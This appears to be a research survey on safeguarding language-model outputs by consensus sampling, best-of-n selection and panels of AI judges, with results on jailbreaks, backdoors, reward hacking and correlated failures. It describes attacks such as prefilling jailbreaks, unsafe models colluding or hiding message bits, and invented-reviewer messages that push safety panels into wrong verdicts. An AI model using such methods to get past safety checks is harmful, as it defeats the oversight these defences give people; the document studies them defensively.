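If every model has the same flaw, no choice of s helps. When all the models are identical and 60% of their answers to a query are harmful, the algorithm accepts the first sample and returns a harmful answer 60% of the time.

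For this reason, Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models. Some jailbreaks work on many models at once, regardless of who trained them. In a talk about the method, Adam Kalai (2025) suggested that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and noted that multiplying that chance by ten leaves little protection. The guarantee is valuable when a safe model would almost never cause the harm, as with a planted security flaw. For more ordinary harms, its value depends on how often different models fail on the same queries.

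### How much the models overlap

The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of the two probabilities they give. If most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap, the unsafe ones cannot make the algorithm abstain every time. In the worked example, an overlap of 0.6 between the two safe models keeps Z at 0.3 or above, whatever the third model does. With an overlap of 0.2, Z could be as low as 0.1. The algorithm might then abstain on 35% of queries with ten rounds, and the developer would need 44 rounds to guarantee an abstention rate below 1%. That would raise the limit on harm from 10 to 44 times the safe models' average.

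For long texts, overlap may be far smaller, because there are many ways to phrase the same content. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of the same web text and combined them one token at a time, keeping only the probability that both models gave to each token. They measured the worst-case multiplier on the safe model's risk in bits, where each bit doubles the multiplier. The average was 0.51 bits per token for models with 125 million parameters and 0.23 for models with 350 million. At 0.23 bits per token, a 100-token answer would reach about 23 bits, or a multiplier of roughly 7 million.

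Such a multiplier can be acceptable for copyright because the chance that a model reproduces a particular passage by accident falls by roughly 3.2 bits per token, much faster than the multiplier grows. The same reasoning applies to long hidden messages, but not to something like a dangerous dose in medical advice, which doesn't become less likely as the answer gets longer.

Kalai and colleagues accept that low overlap is a central limitation, but say it may not shrink so fast because a good model adapts to the text already written. For example, once an answer has used one punctuation style, another model is likely to continue it. They also suggest limiting the method to short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, or having large models give hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer. A developer could also accept answers more readily,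 but making acceptance up to 2^L times as likely raises the limit on harm by the same factor.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested consensus sampling on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had trained both to end their answers with a joke, the desired behaviour. They had also trained one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:", which stood in for unwanted behaviour. The algorithm abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 attempts at each, because almost every answer from one model had an opening that the other would hardly ever write.

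Agreement on individual tokens worked much better. For each token, Narang and colleagues took the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescaled them to sum to 1. The combined system ended 305 of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening, because it could reject a disputed token without losing the rest of the answer. But each rescaling can increase the worst-case multiplier, as in the copyright experiment, so the theoretical guarantee weakens as the answer gets longer.

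Narang and colleagues also varied how many models shared a flaw. They combined four models, of which one, two or three had been trained on harmful medical advice, and required three of the four to support each token. The system gave bad advice in 1 of 80 answers with one harmful model, 13 with two and 36 with three. The researchers warn that a single actor could manufacture agreement by posing as several independent sources of training data.

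The method also requires access to the models' probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The proof assumes that the reported probabilities are genuine, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model that could misreport them.

### One prompt at a time

The theorem applies to each query separately, so the deployment harm rate is at most R times the risk of the s safest models on each query, averaged over all queries. These models can differ between queries, so no single model has to be safe on every query.

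But small risks still add up over many answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that unsafe models can hide at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a message in one answer, or about 3.5 bits when R = 10. A thousand answers that each carried that much would hold about 3,500 bits, enough for some 430 characters of text. The theorem also doesn't cover harm that arises only when individually harmless answers are combined, and how to extend the method to agents that take many steps is an open question. The earlier copyright guarantee has the same weakness. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that the guarantee offers no protection against someone who uses many prompts, and proves that a model can satisfy it and still enable verbatim copying.

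### Removing abstention

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling abstains too often and is vulnerable when unsafe models work together. If those models give safe answers very low probabilities, the algorithm rejects more of them, and harmful answers become relatively more likely to get through.

This can raise the share of harmful answers among those delivered, although the theorem still holds because it limits harm per query received. The share can be as high as the average risk of the s safest models divided by Z. That upper limit is 3.3 in a million in the worked example, but it would be one in a thousand if Z fell to 0.001.

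Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always gives an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it makes a shortlist of up to s answers that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models assign to it, then delivers the answer with the largest sum. This stops unsafe models from blocking a safe answer by giving it a low probability. However, if an unsafe model put nearly all its probability on one harmful answer and that answer made the shortlist, it would have a large sum.

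The limit on harm gains a second term, (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where ρ is the chance that the last step delivers harm. In the worked example, if ρ were one half, the second term would be 1.4%, or 1,400 times the original limit of one in 100,000. Cui and colleagues argue that this term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true when Z = 0.3, because 50 rounds would all fail in fewer than one in 50 million queries. But if Z is one in a million, even 1,000 rounds would all fail 99.9% of the time, and the last step would choose almost every answer.

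Kalai and colleagues prove that changing the last step cannot fully avoid this problem, because any rule that always answers has a worst-case risk at least 1/Z times the average risk of s safe models. That factor is only 3.3 in the worked example, but it is a million if Z is one in a million. A system that never abstains therefore needs either models that overlap substantially or another source of safe answers.

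Cui and colleagues compared the two methods in 8,000 simulated runs. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of Qwen models on harmful requests, and altered these to create the unsafe models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a "safe rate", the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also gives the abstention rate, and the remaining runs must have ended with an answer from an unsafe model:

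| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model | Consensus sampling: no answer | Consensus sampling: unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model | Reliable version: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The safe rate is much higher for the reliable version, partly because this measure counts an abstention as a failure. Per query, the reliable version delivers more answers from unsafe models than consensus sampling does in all three settings, and about twice as many when the unsafe models collude. But a smaller share of its delivered answers comes from unsafe models. Under collusion, that share is 32%, compared with about 92% for consensus sampling.

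Neither count measures harm directly. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer, and consensus sampling is designed to accept such an answer if the other models might have written it too.

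## Experiments with selection as a safeguard

Consensus sampling needs several models and access to their probabilities. A developer with one model and a scorer can use best-of-n instead. In theory, the chance of delivering a harmful answer can then be anywhere from p^n to 1 − (1 − p)^n, depending on the scorer. Experiments can show where real scorers fall in that range, but many have measured only the quality of the delivered answer, and most of those that measured harm used prompts designed to cause it.

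### Extra samples against a jailbreak

The most favourable results come from *Saffron-1*, which measured harm under attack. The researchers attacked Meta's Llama 3 8B by prefilling, or writing the first few words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. They generated many continuations of up to 32 tokens and used Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, to choose among them.

They compared best-of-n with two kinds of search. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the best-scored ones at each step. Monte Carlo tree search explores branching continuations and can look ahead before choosing one. Each method had about as much computation as best-of-32. The fifth method in the table is the researchers' own. The figures show how often the attack succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts:

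| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 method | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Search did worse than plain best-of-n mainly because it uses more computation. Best-of-n runs the scorer once per finished answer, while search runs it on every partial answer it considers. When beam search considered four continuations at each step instead of two, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Best-of-n brought attack success to about 50% with only 90 trillion. The researchers add that search on maths problems can also use voting to check final answers, which isn't possible when answers are open-ended.

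The paper's own method is a beam search with a modified Llama Guard that scores every possible next token in one call. Widening the search from 1 partial answer to 64 lowered attack success on Harmful HEx-PHI from 83% to 34%. The method needed about 60 trillion operations to reduce attack success to 40%, compared with about 190 trillion for the best of the other methods.

These are real reductions, but 58% is a high failure rate for best-of-32. If every prompt had the same 89.7% chance of a harmful continuation, all 32 samples would be harmful only 3% of the time. Either the attack made almost every sample harmful for many prompts, or Llama Guard selected harmful continuations when safe ones were available.

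The choice of judge affects which explanation is more likely. Tan, Dong and colleagues write in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (2026) that they follow *Saffron-1* in using Llama Guard 3 1B to decide whether an attack succeeded. If the same classifier both selects and judges the answers, its mistakes don't show up in the results. The 58% would then mean that the classifier rejected all the samples on most prompts, and a better judge might find more harmful answers among those the classifier accepted.

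### Selection without refusal

Tan and colleagues also measured harm under attack. They tested four published jailbreak methods on two older models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, using the scorer from *Saffron-1*. Best-of-n barely helped. When they used four candidates instead of one, attack success fell from 84–100% to 72–92% on Vicuna, depending on the attack, and from 24–38% to 18–26% on Llama 2. Four candidates are far fewer than 32, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results.

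The paper's own defence, SEAT, writes four answers in parallel and tracks the risk of each. At every step, it multiplies the probability of each likely next token by the scorer's estimate of the chance that the token is unsafe, adds up the products, and updates a running average with the total. If all four answers look too risky at the same point, SEAT refuses the request. Otherwise, it returns the answer with the best safety score. SEAT reduced the attack success rate to 0–6% on Vicuna and 2–8% on Llama 2.

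Nearly all of this improvement came from refusing. When Tan and colleagues tested a version on Vicuna that always gave the safest of its candidate answers and never refused, attacks succeeded 64% to 82% of the time. That version also lacked the running average, but attacks succeeded only 0% to 4% of the time against another version that lacked the average and could still refuse. With only one answer at a time, SEAT had a 0% attack success rate for all four attacks on Vicuna, so the extra candidates did not make it safer there.

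The extra candidates also led SEAT to refuse fewer harmless requests, because it was more likely to find an acceptable answer. This matches the earlier calculation for a detector that misses some harm, in which extra samples mainly prevented abstentions.

The strictness of the refusal rule matters more than the number of candidates. SEAT refuses when every answer's safety score falls below a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.75, one of the attacks succeeded 2% of the time on Vicuna, and SEAT refused 3% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Linux. At 0.85, the attack never succeeded, but SEAT refused 57% of the harmless questions. At 0.60, SEAT refused none of them, but the attack succeeded 70% of the time. The default worked less well for Llama 2, where SEAT refused 10% and 26% of the questions in two harmless sets.

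The scorer is a modified version of the classifier that judged the attacks, so both may miss the same harmful answers. But Tan and colleagues also had a much larger Qwen model rate the answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). SEAT's answers on Vicuna averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for the four attacks, which suggests that the low attack rates are not just due to shared errors.

### Better answers, more harm

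Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, measured both harm and quality, and changed only the rule for choosing among eight samples. They trained six models on safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models, which gave 42 combinations. They then tested best-of-8 on three sets of harmful prompts, a set of maths problems (GSM8K) and a general-knowledge test (MMLU). The table gives the average change compared with a single sample:

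| How the system chose | Attack success, three prompt sets | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5%, −0.3%, +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Lowest perplexity | +26.2%, +31.8%, +8.0% | +5.1% | +1.7% |
| Highest self-certainty | +46.2%, +75.5%, +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Least like the original model | −28.2%, −31.3%, −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |

Choosing at random changed little, as expected for a rule unrelated to harm. Perplexity is low when a model gives its own text a high probability, and self-certainty is high when the model strongly favours particular tokens. Researchers use both to pick correct maths answers, on the assumption that models are more confident when they are right. Here, choosing by perplexity improved the maths and knowledge scores but made attacks more successful on all three prompt sets, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the added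 harm.

The last rule compares the trained model's internal state at the end of each answer with that of the same model before the safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the two states were more alike for harmful answers, so the rule picks the answer for which they differ most. It reduced harm without using a safety classifier, but noticeably lowered quality. The three prompt sets contain only attacks and harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about how any of these rules affects harm on ordinary questions.

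A developer can also combine quality and safety in a single score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty from an answer's quality score when its harm score exceeds a limit. With ten candidates, over 90% of the delivered answers were safe, compared with 60% for an earlier training method, Safe RLHF. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from drawing ten candidates.

The paper also proves that if at least one candidate is within the limit, the delivered answer's harm score is at most ε above it. This holds when quality scores run from 0 to R and the penalty is at least R/ε for each unit of harm score above the limit. An answer that exceeds the limit by more than ε loses more than R points, so its total is below zero and any candidate within the limit beats it. A limit on the average harm score would be weaker because, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian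 Reward Augmentation* (2026) notes, controlling only the average can miss rare but severe failures. However, the guarantee covers only the harm score, and a harmful answer can still receive a low score.

### Reward hacking

In best-of-n, reward hacking means that beyond some number of samples, the selected answer's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. The winner's curse causes this, so it can happen without any intent on the model's part.

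Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. A developer who finds a peak therefore won't find a higher one at a larger n.

We can see why quality can rise and then fall by replacing each answer's score with its rank u, the proportion of samples that score lower. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The rank of the highest-scoring of n samples has density n × u^(n−1), which shifts towards 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the true quality of answers at rank u, the selected answer's average quality is the integral of r(u) × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1.

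Suppose true quality equals rank, except that the 5% of answers with the highest scores are harmful and have a quality of zero. The average quality is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1), and the chance of delivering harm is 1 − 0.95^n:

| Samples | Average true quality | Chance of delivering harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.39 | 56% |
| 64 | 0.04 | 96% |

Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging, which means limiting how strongly the system selects for a high score. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which average true quality stops rising, which is 4 in this example. It needs a set of answers with their scores and their true quality, the latter perhaps measured by a judge that is too expensive to use on every query.

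They tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, all from a small Pythia model. An established reward model provided the "true" quality, and much smaller models trained to imitate it scored the answers. With some of these scorers, true quality rose and then fell, and stopping at the peak avoided the loss. They also tried a softer rule that picks at random but favours higher scores. In a simulation where the scorer ranked the top 5% of answers backwards, this rule gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards.

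These experiments measured only quality, and the number of samples, n, that gives the best quality can be bad for safety. In the example, average quality peaks at four samples, but the chance of delivering a harmful answer is almost four times that of a single sample. The increase is larger when harm is rarer. If only the top-scoring 0.1% of answers are harmful, quality peaks at 31 samples, where the chance of delivering a harmful answer is about 3%, or 30 times the single-sample rate. Rare failures barely affect the average, so a developer who tunes n for average quality keeps adding samples long after harm has started to rise. To limit harm, the developer would have to measure it directly when choosing n, using enough labelled examples of the rare harmful answers.

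### Filtering before choosing

One remedy is to discard the answers that a safety classifier rejects and then pick the highest-scoring answer from the rest. However, the harmful answers that the classifier misses may also score highest, as in the earlier calculation. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study when this happens. They define safety hacking as delivering a harmful answer that passes the safety filter.

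Whether drawing more samples makes a harmful answer likely depends on the highest-scoring answers that pass the filter. If the share of safe answers among those that pass and score above a given level falls toward zero as that level rises, the probability of delivering a harmful answer approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

Wachi and colleagues prove that drawing more samples to select from can make harm likely, however small the average errors of the filter and the scorer are. If a fraction ε of samples is harmful but passes the filter, a number of samples proportional to 1/ε can be enough.

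The experiments with language models measured delivered harm and split it into two parts. The first was the chance that a batch contained a harmful answer that passed the filter, and the second was the chance that such an answer then outranked every safe one. The second chance increased with the batch size, n, and drove the rise in delivered harm.

One suggested remedy is to keep the final choice close to a random pick among the answers that pass. Let κ be the share of those answers that are harmful, and let C measure how far the selection rule departs from a random pick, with C = 1 when the pick is random. The chance of delivering a harmful answer then differs from κ by at most √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)), regardless of the number of samples.

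This limit is weak for rare harm. With κ at one in 10,000 and C = 2, it allows a harm rate of about 1%, a hundredfold increase. A rule can do better if it also limits how strongly it favours any single answer, as Wachi and colleagues' proposed method does. If no answer is more than twice as likely to be chosen as in a random pick, the harm rate can at most double. The only reliable way to reduce κ itself is to improve the filter or the model.

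### Penalising unusual answers

A scorer is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it saw in training. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) correct for this by training a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the answer's score, a penalty they call "caution".

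They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B with up to 512 samples per question, measuring only whether the chosen answer was correct. In each cell, the first figure is the highest accuracy at any number of samples and the second is the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Scorer alone | Scorer with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
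| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses from drawing too many samples, especially on school maths, the only type of question the network had trained on. In one example, the scorer ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On the two harder tests, the system did better without the scorer, choosing only the most typical answer.

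Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they did not test it. It could help when harmful answers to a query are rare and the scorer overrates them. If a jailbreak makes most answers harmful, however, a refusal might be the unusual answer, and the penalty could remove it. The result would also depend on the training data, because the network learns from it which answers are typical.

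*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts how strongly the system selects for each query, based on how common extremely high scores are. This improved results on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, but those tests did not measure harm either.

Both methods concern the scorer, but variety among the candidates matters too. In a stress test reported in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found that best-of-n was more likely to return harmful answers when the candidates were similar.

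### Ordinary queries

To test whether selection lowers the deployment harm rate, researchers would need to compare the harm rates of single samples and of answers delivered after selection, using ordinary queries. No one appears to have published such an experiment in 2026. Tan and colleagues assembled a mixed set of queries (70% benign, 20% harmless but alarming and 10% harmful), but they used it to measure speed. SEAT averaged 29 seconds per query, compared with 23 for ordinary greedy decoding.

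Tests on harmful prompts can't replace this comparison. A successful attack can push p(x) close to 1, so even a perfect scorer may have no safe answer to select. On most ordinary queries, p(x) is presumably tiny and almost every batch contains many safe answers. The result then depends on whether the scorer ranks a rare harmful answer above the safe ones when one appears. Best-of-n could therefore do little against jailbreaks while removing most of the harm in ordinary use, or it could reduce attack success while making a rare medical error more common.

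Such an experiment would need many samples. If one single-sample answer in 100,000 were harmful, a million queries would yield only about ten harmful answers, and testing best-of-16 on the same queries would take 16 million samples. The researchers would also need a judge independent of the scorer and would have to count refusals separately.

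## Do different models fail on the same queries?

If a model answers a query harmfully every time, more samples from it will not produce a safe answer. A different model might, if it doesn't fail on the same queries. Software engineers tested a similar idea four decades ago.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had shown mathematically that separately written programs need not fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the classic test of whether such programs fail independently in practice. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with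 those of an older, heavily tested version.

The programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, or 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at the rates in the paper, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Programmers often misunderstood the same things. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because of this fault, one program failed on 231 tests and another on 37, and the second failed only when the first did. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all affected programs from both universities, so the programmers'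 different backgrounds did not prevent them.

Voting would still have helped a lot. The paper's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions failed on about 37 tests in a million, 19 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold over the average single version.

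Knight and Leveson concluded that systems built with N-version programming may be less reliable than we would expect if their versions failed independently, but they did not conclude that the method never works. Its supporters disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest in the method has since revived because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program.

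### The co-failure rate

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes a similar comparison of 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and small open-weight models. It counts wrong answers, not harmful ones.

Chen writes β for the co-failure rate, the share of queries on which every model fails. A system that must return one of the models' answers will be wrong on all of those queries, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. This limit applies to majority votes and to routers, which pick one model for each query, but not to a system that reads the models' answers and writes a new one.

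On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time, and all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one could therefore have added 11.2 percentage points.

Real systems gain much less. Chen tested four routers with 15 models on a different mix of questions. The best router captured about 9% of the possible gain, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Another router, GPT-5 mini given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

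Across all 455 possible groups of three, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. Diversity helped when the models were about equally accurate, with three different models beating three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

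### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Researchers usually report how strongly the errors of two models correlate, averaged over all pairs. Chen proves that this cannot determine the co-failure rate of three or more models. Suppose three models each fail on 10 of 100 queries, and each pair fails together on 4. Two very different patterns fit this description:

| Number of models that fail | Queries in pattern A | Queries in pattern B |
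|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 12 |
| Exactly one | 18 | 6 |
| None | 78 | 82 |

The correlation is 0.33 for every pair in both patterns, but the co-failure rate is 4% in A and zero in B. If failing means giving a harmful answer, a perfect harm detector could always find a safe answer in B. A majority vote would return a harmful answer on 12 queries in B, more than any of the models would alone, and on only 4 in A. So a low co-failure rate helps only a system that can tell which answers are safe.

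On MATH-500, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, which is the 5.2% above (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen compared this with two predictions from pairwise correlations, 2.1% using the average correlation and 2.3% using a separate correlation for every pair. Both predictions assume that a model fails on a problem when a hidden score falls below some level, and that these scores are normally distributed and correlated between models.

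These predictions depend heavily on the type of correlation used. The formula needs the correlation between hidden scores, but an earlier version of the analysis used the correlation between right-or-wrong results. That gave a prediction of 0.16% and made the real rate look 32 times the predicted rate, when the correct factor is about 2.5.

Chen attributes the remaining gap to problems that every model fails on. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of queries, and each independently fails on 10% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 5.95% of queries, three all fail on about 5.1%, and ten on almost exactly 5%. The first few extra models remove nearly all the independent failures, so adding more barely helps. The MATH-500 results fit this pattern, because the pairwise prediction is accurate for two models and gets steadily worse as the group grows.

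Seventeen problems are not many, and some may reflect grading errors, since a faulty answer key would make every model look wrong on the same problem. Chen regraded all the answers after finding that the original grading program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points. The best model's 83.6% is also low for a frontier model on this benchmark.

How often models all fail on the same question also depends on the question's format. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). With only a few options, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. A multiple-choice safety test could therefore understate how often models fail together when they write freely. In programming, all 18 models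 tested failed on 5 of 63 hard problems.

### Two models and rare failures

For just two models, the correlation does determine the co-failure rate, provided that we also know how often each model fails. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate under independence and the second is the excess due to correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study pairs of models that accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, mainly with probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

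Pairs of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the share was higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%), even though their correlation was lower. These models made many mistakes, so much overlap would have occurred by chance. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors.

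Correlation matters far more when failures are rare. If two models each fail on one query in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same query about once in a million. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 361 in a million, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 261. At these rates, almost all shared failures come from correlation, so choosing less similar models could help much more than it did in the experiment. Even with a correlation of 0.26, adding the second model and a perfect way to choose between the two would remove only about 74% of failures, compared with 99.9% if failures were independent.

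Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. After they corrected for a tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

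### How many judges a panel is worth

Developers also combine models as judges, for example to decide which answer to deliver or whether an answer is harmful. A common way to measure how much their errors overlap is the effective number of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges, in the sense that their average vote is equally noisy.

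Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common human label counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

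All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label, and these made up about 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right on 94% if the judges had been independent, with similar individual error rates.

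Across four datasets, established methods for better combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of judges to 1.9.

People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the judges' "errors" are debatable. But that disagreement does not explain most of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges would.

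Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate on this test, but their remaining mistakes overlapped more. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs for safety training, the ten small judges were equivalent to 2.9 independent judges and the three frontier judges again to 1.4.

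A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. On the general test, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.8 but was right only 91.5% of the time. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel was right more often than the frontier judges, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

The effective number can rise even as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues showed this by reversing the correct labels on pairs where several judges biased towards one answer position had supported the same answer. As they reversed more labels, up to 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority's decisions became less reliable. Because they created the failure artificially, the result doesn't show how common such cases are, but it confirms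 that an average over all pairs can miss a group of judges that fail together.

### Safety reviewers under pressure

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open-weight models judge whether prompts, answers and descriptions of actions were unsafe. The panel flagged an item if at least four models did. Working alone, the average model wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items, while the panel wrongly flagged 21.6%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have wrongly flagged only 8.6%. Overlapping errors therefore eliminated nearly half of the expected improvement.

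Hu and Qu then showed the models a message in which six invented reviewers all gave the wrong label. As a control, they used a message in which the six reviewers abstained:

| | Reviewers abstain | Reviewers give the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items flagged, average model | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Harmless items flagged, panel | 43.0% | 100% |
| Harmful items missed, average model | 8.2% | 22.1% |
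| Harmful items missed, panel | 6.3% | 7.7% |

With the wrong label, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. Voting increased errors because the message pushed most of the models' error rates far above 50%. A majority would almost always have been wrong even if the models' remaining errors had been independent.

The panel missed few additional harmful items because only one of the six models regularly gave in to pressure to label items safe, and the others outvoted it. A system that blocks whatever this panel flags would therefore mostly lose harmless answers.

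A different message might do more damage. When a single "senior reviewer" called harmful items safe, one model changed 99% of its correct verdicts, another changed 76%, and two changed about a third each. The other two changed none. The panel needs four votes to flag an item, so a harmful item would get through if three of the six models changed their verdicts.

Newer models were not reliably more resistant to the invented reviewers. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 mini wrongly changed its verdict on 8% to 20% of harmless items, depending on the dataset, while the more recent GPT-5.4 mini did so on 12% to 58%. Hu and Qu suggest keeping each reviewer's context separate, which would block this kind of shared message. They used scripted messages, so a live discussion between models might have different effects.

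### Choosing models that differ

The best evidence that diversity helps comes from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers of each pair of models compress together, because texts with similar structure compress into a smaller file than unrelated ones. After correcting for length and character frequency, they used the results to find the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models.

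They compared these groups with equally capable ones on ten benchmarks in subjects such as maths, science and reasoning. Under a majority vote, which required three of the five models to give the same answer, the diverse groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers, 11.4 per 100 questions compared with 12.7 (the 95% interval for the difference is 0.35 to 2.17). They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 compared with 71.6.

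The advantage disappeared when four of the five models had to agree. The diverse groups then abstained more often and were no more accurate when they did answer. When all groups answered the same number of questions, the diverse groups gave as many wrong answers as the others. A developer who already requires near-unanimity would therefore gain little from using diverse groups.

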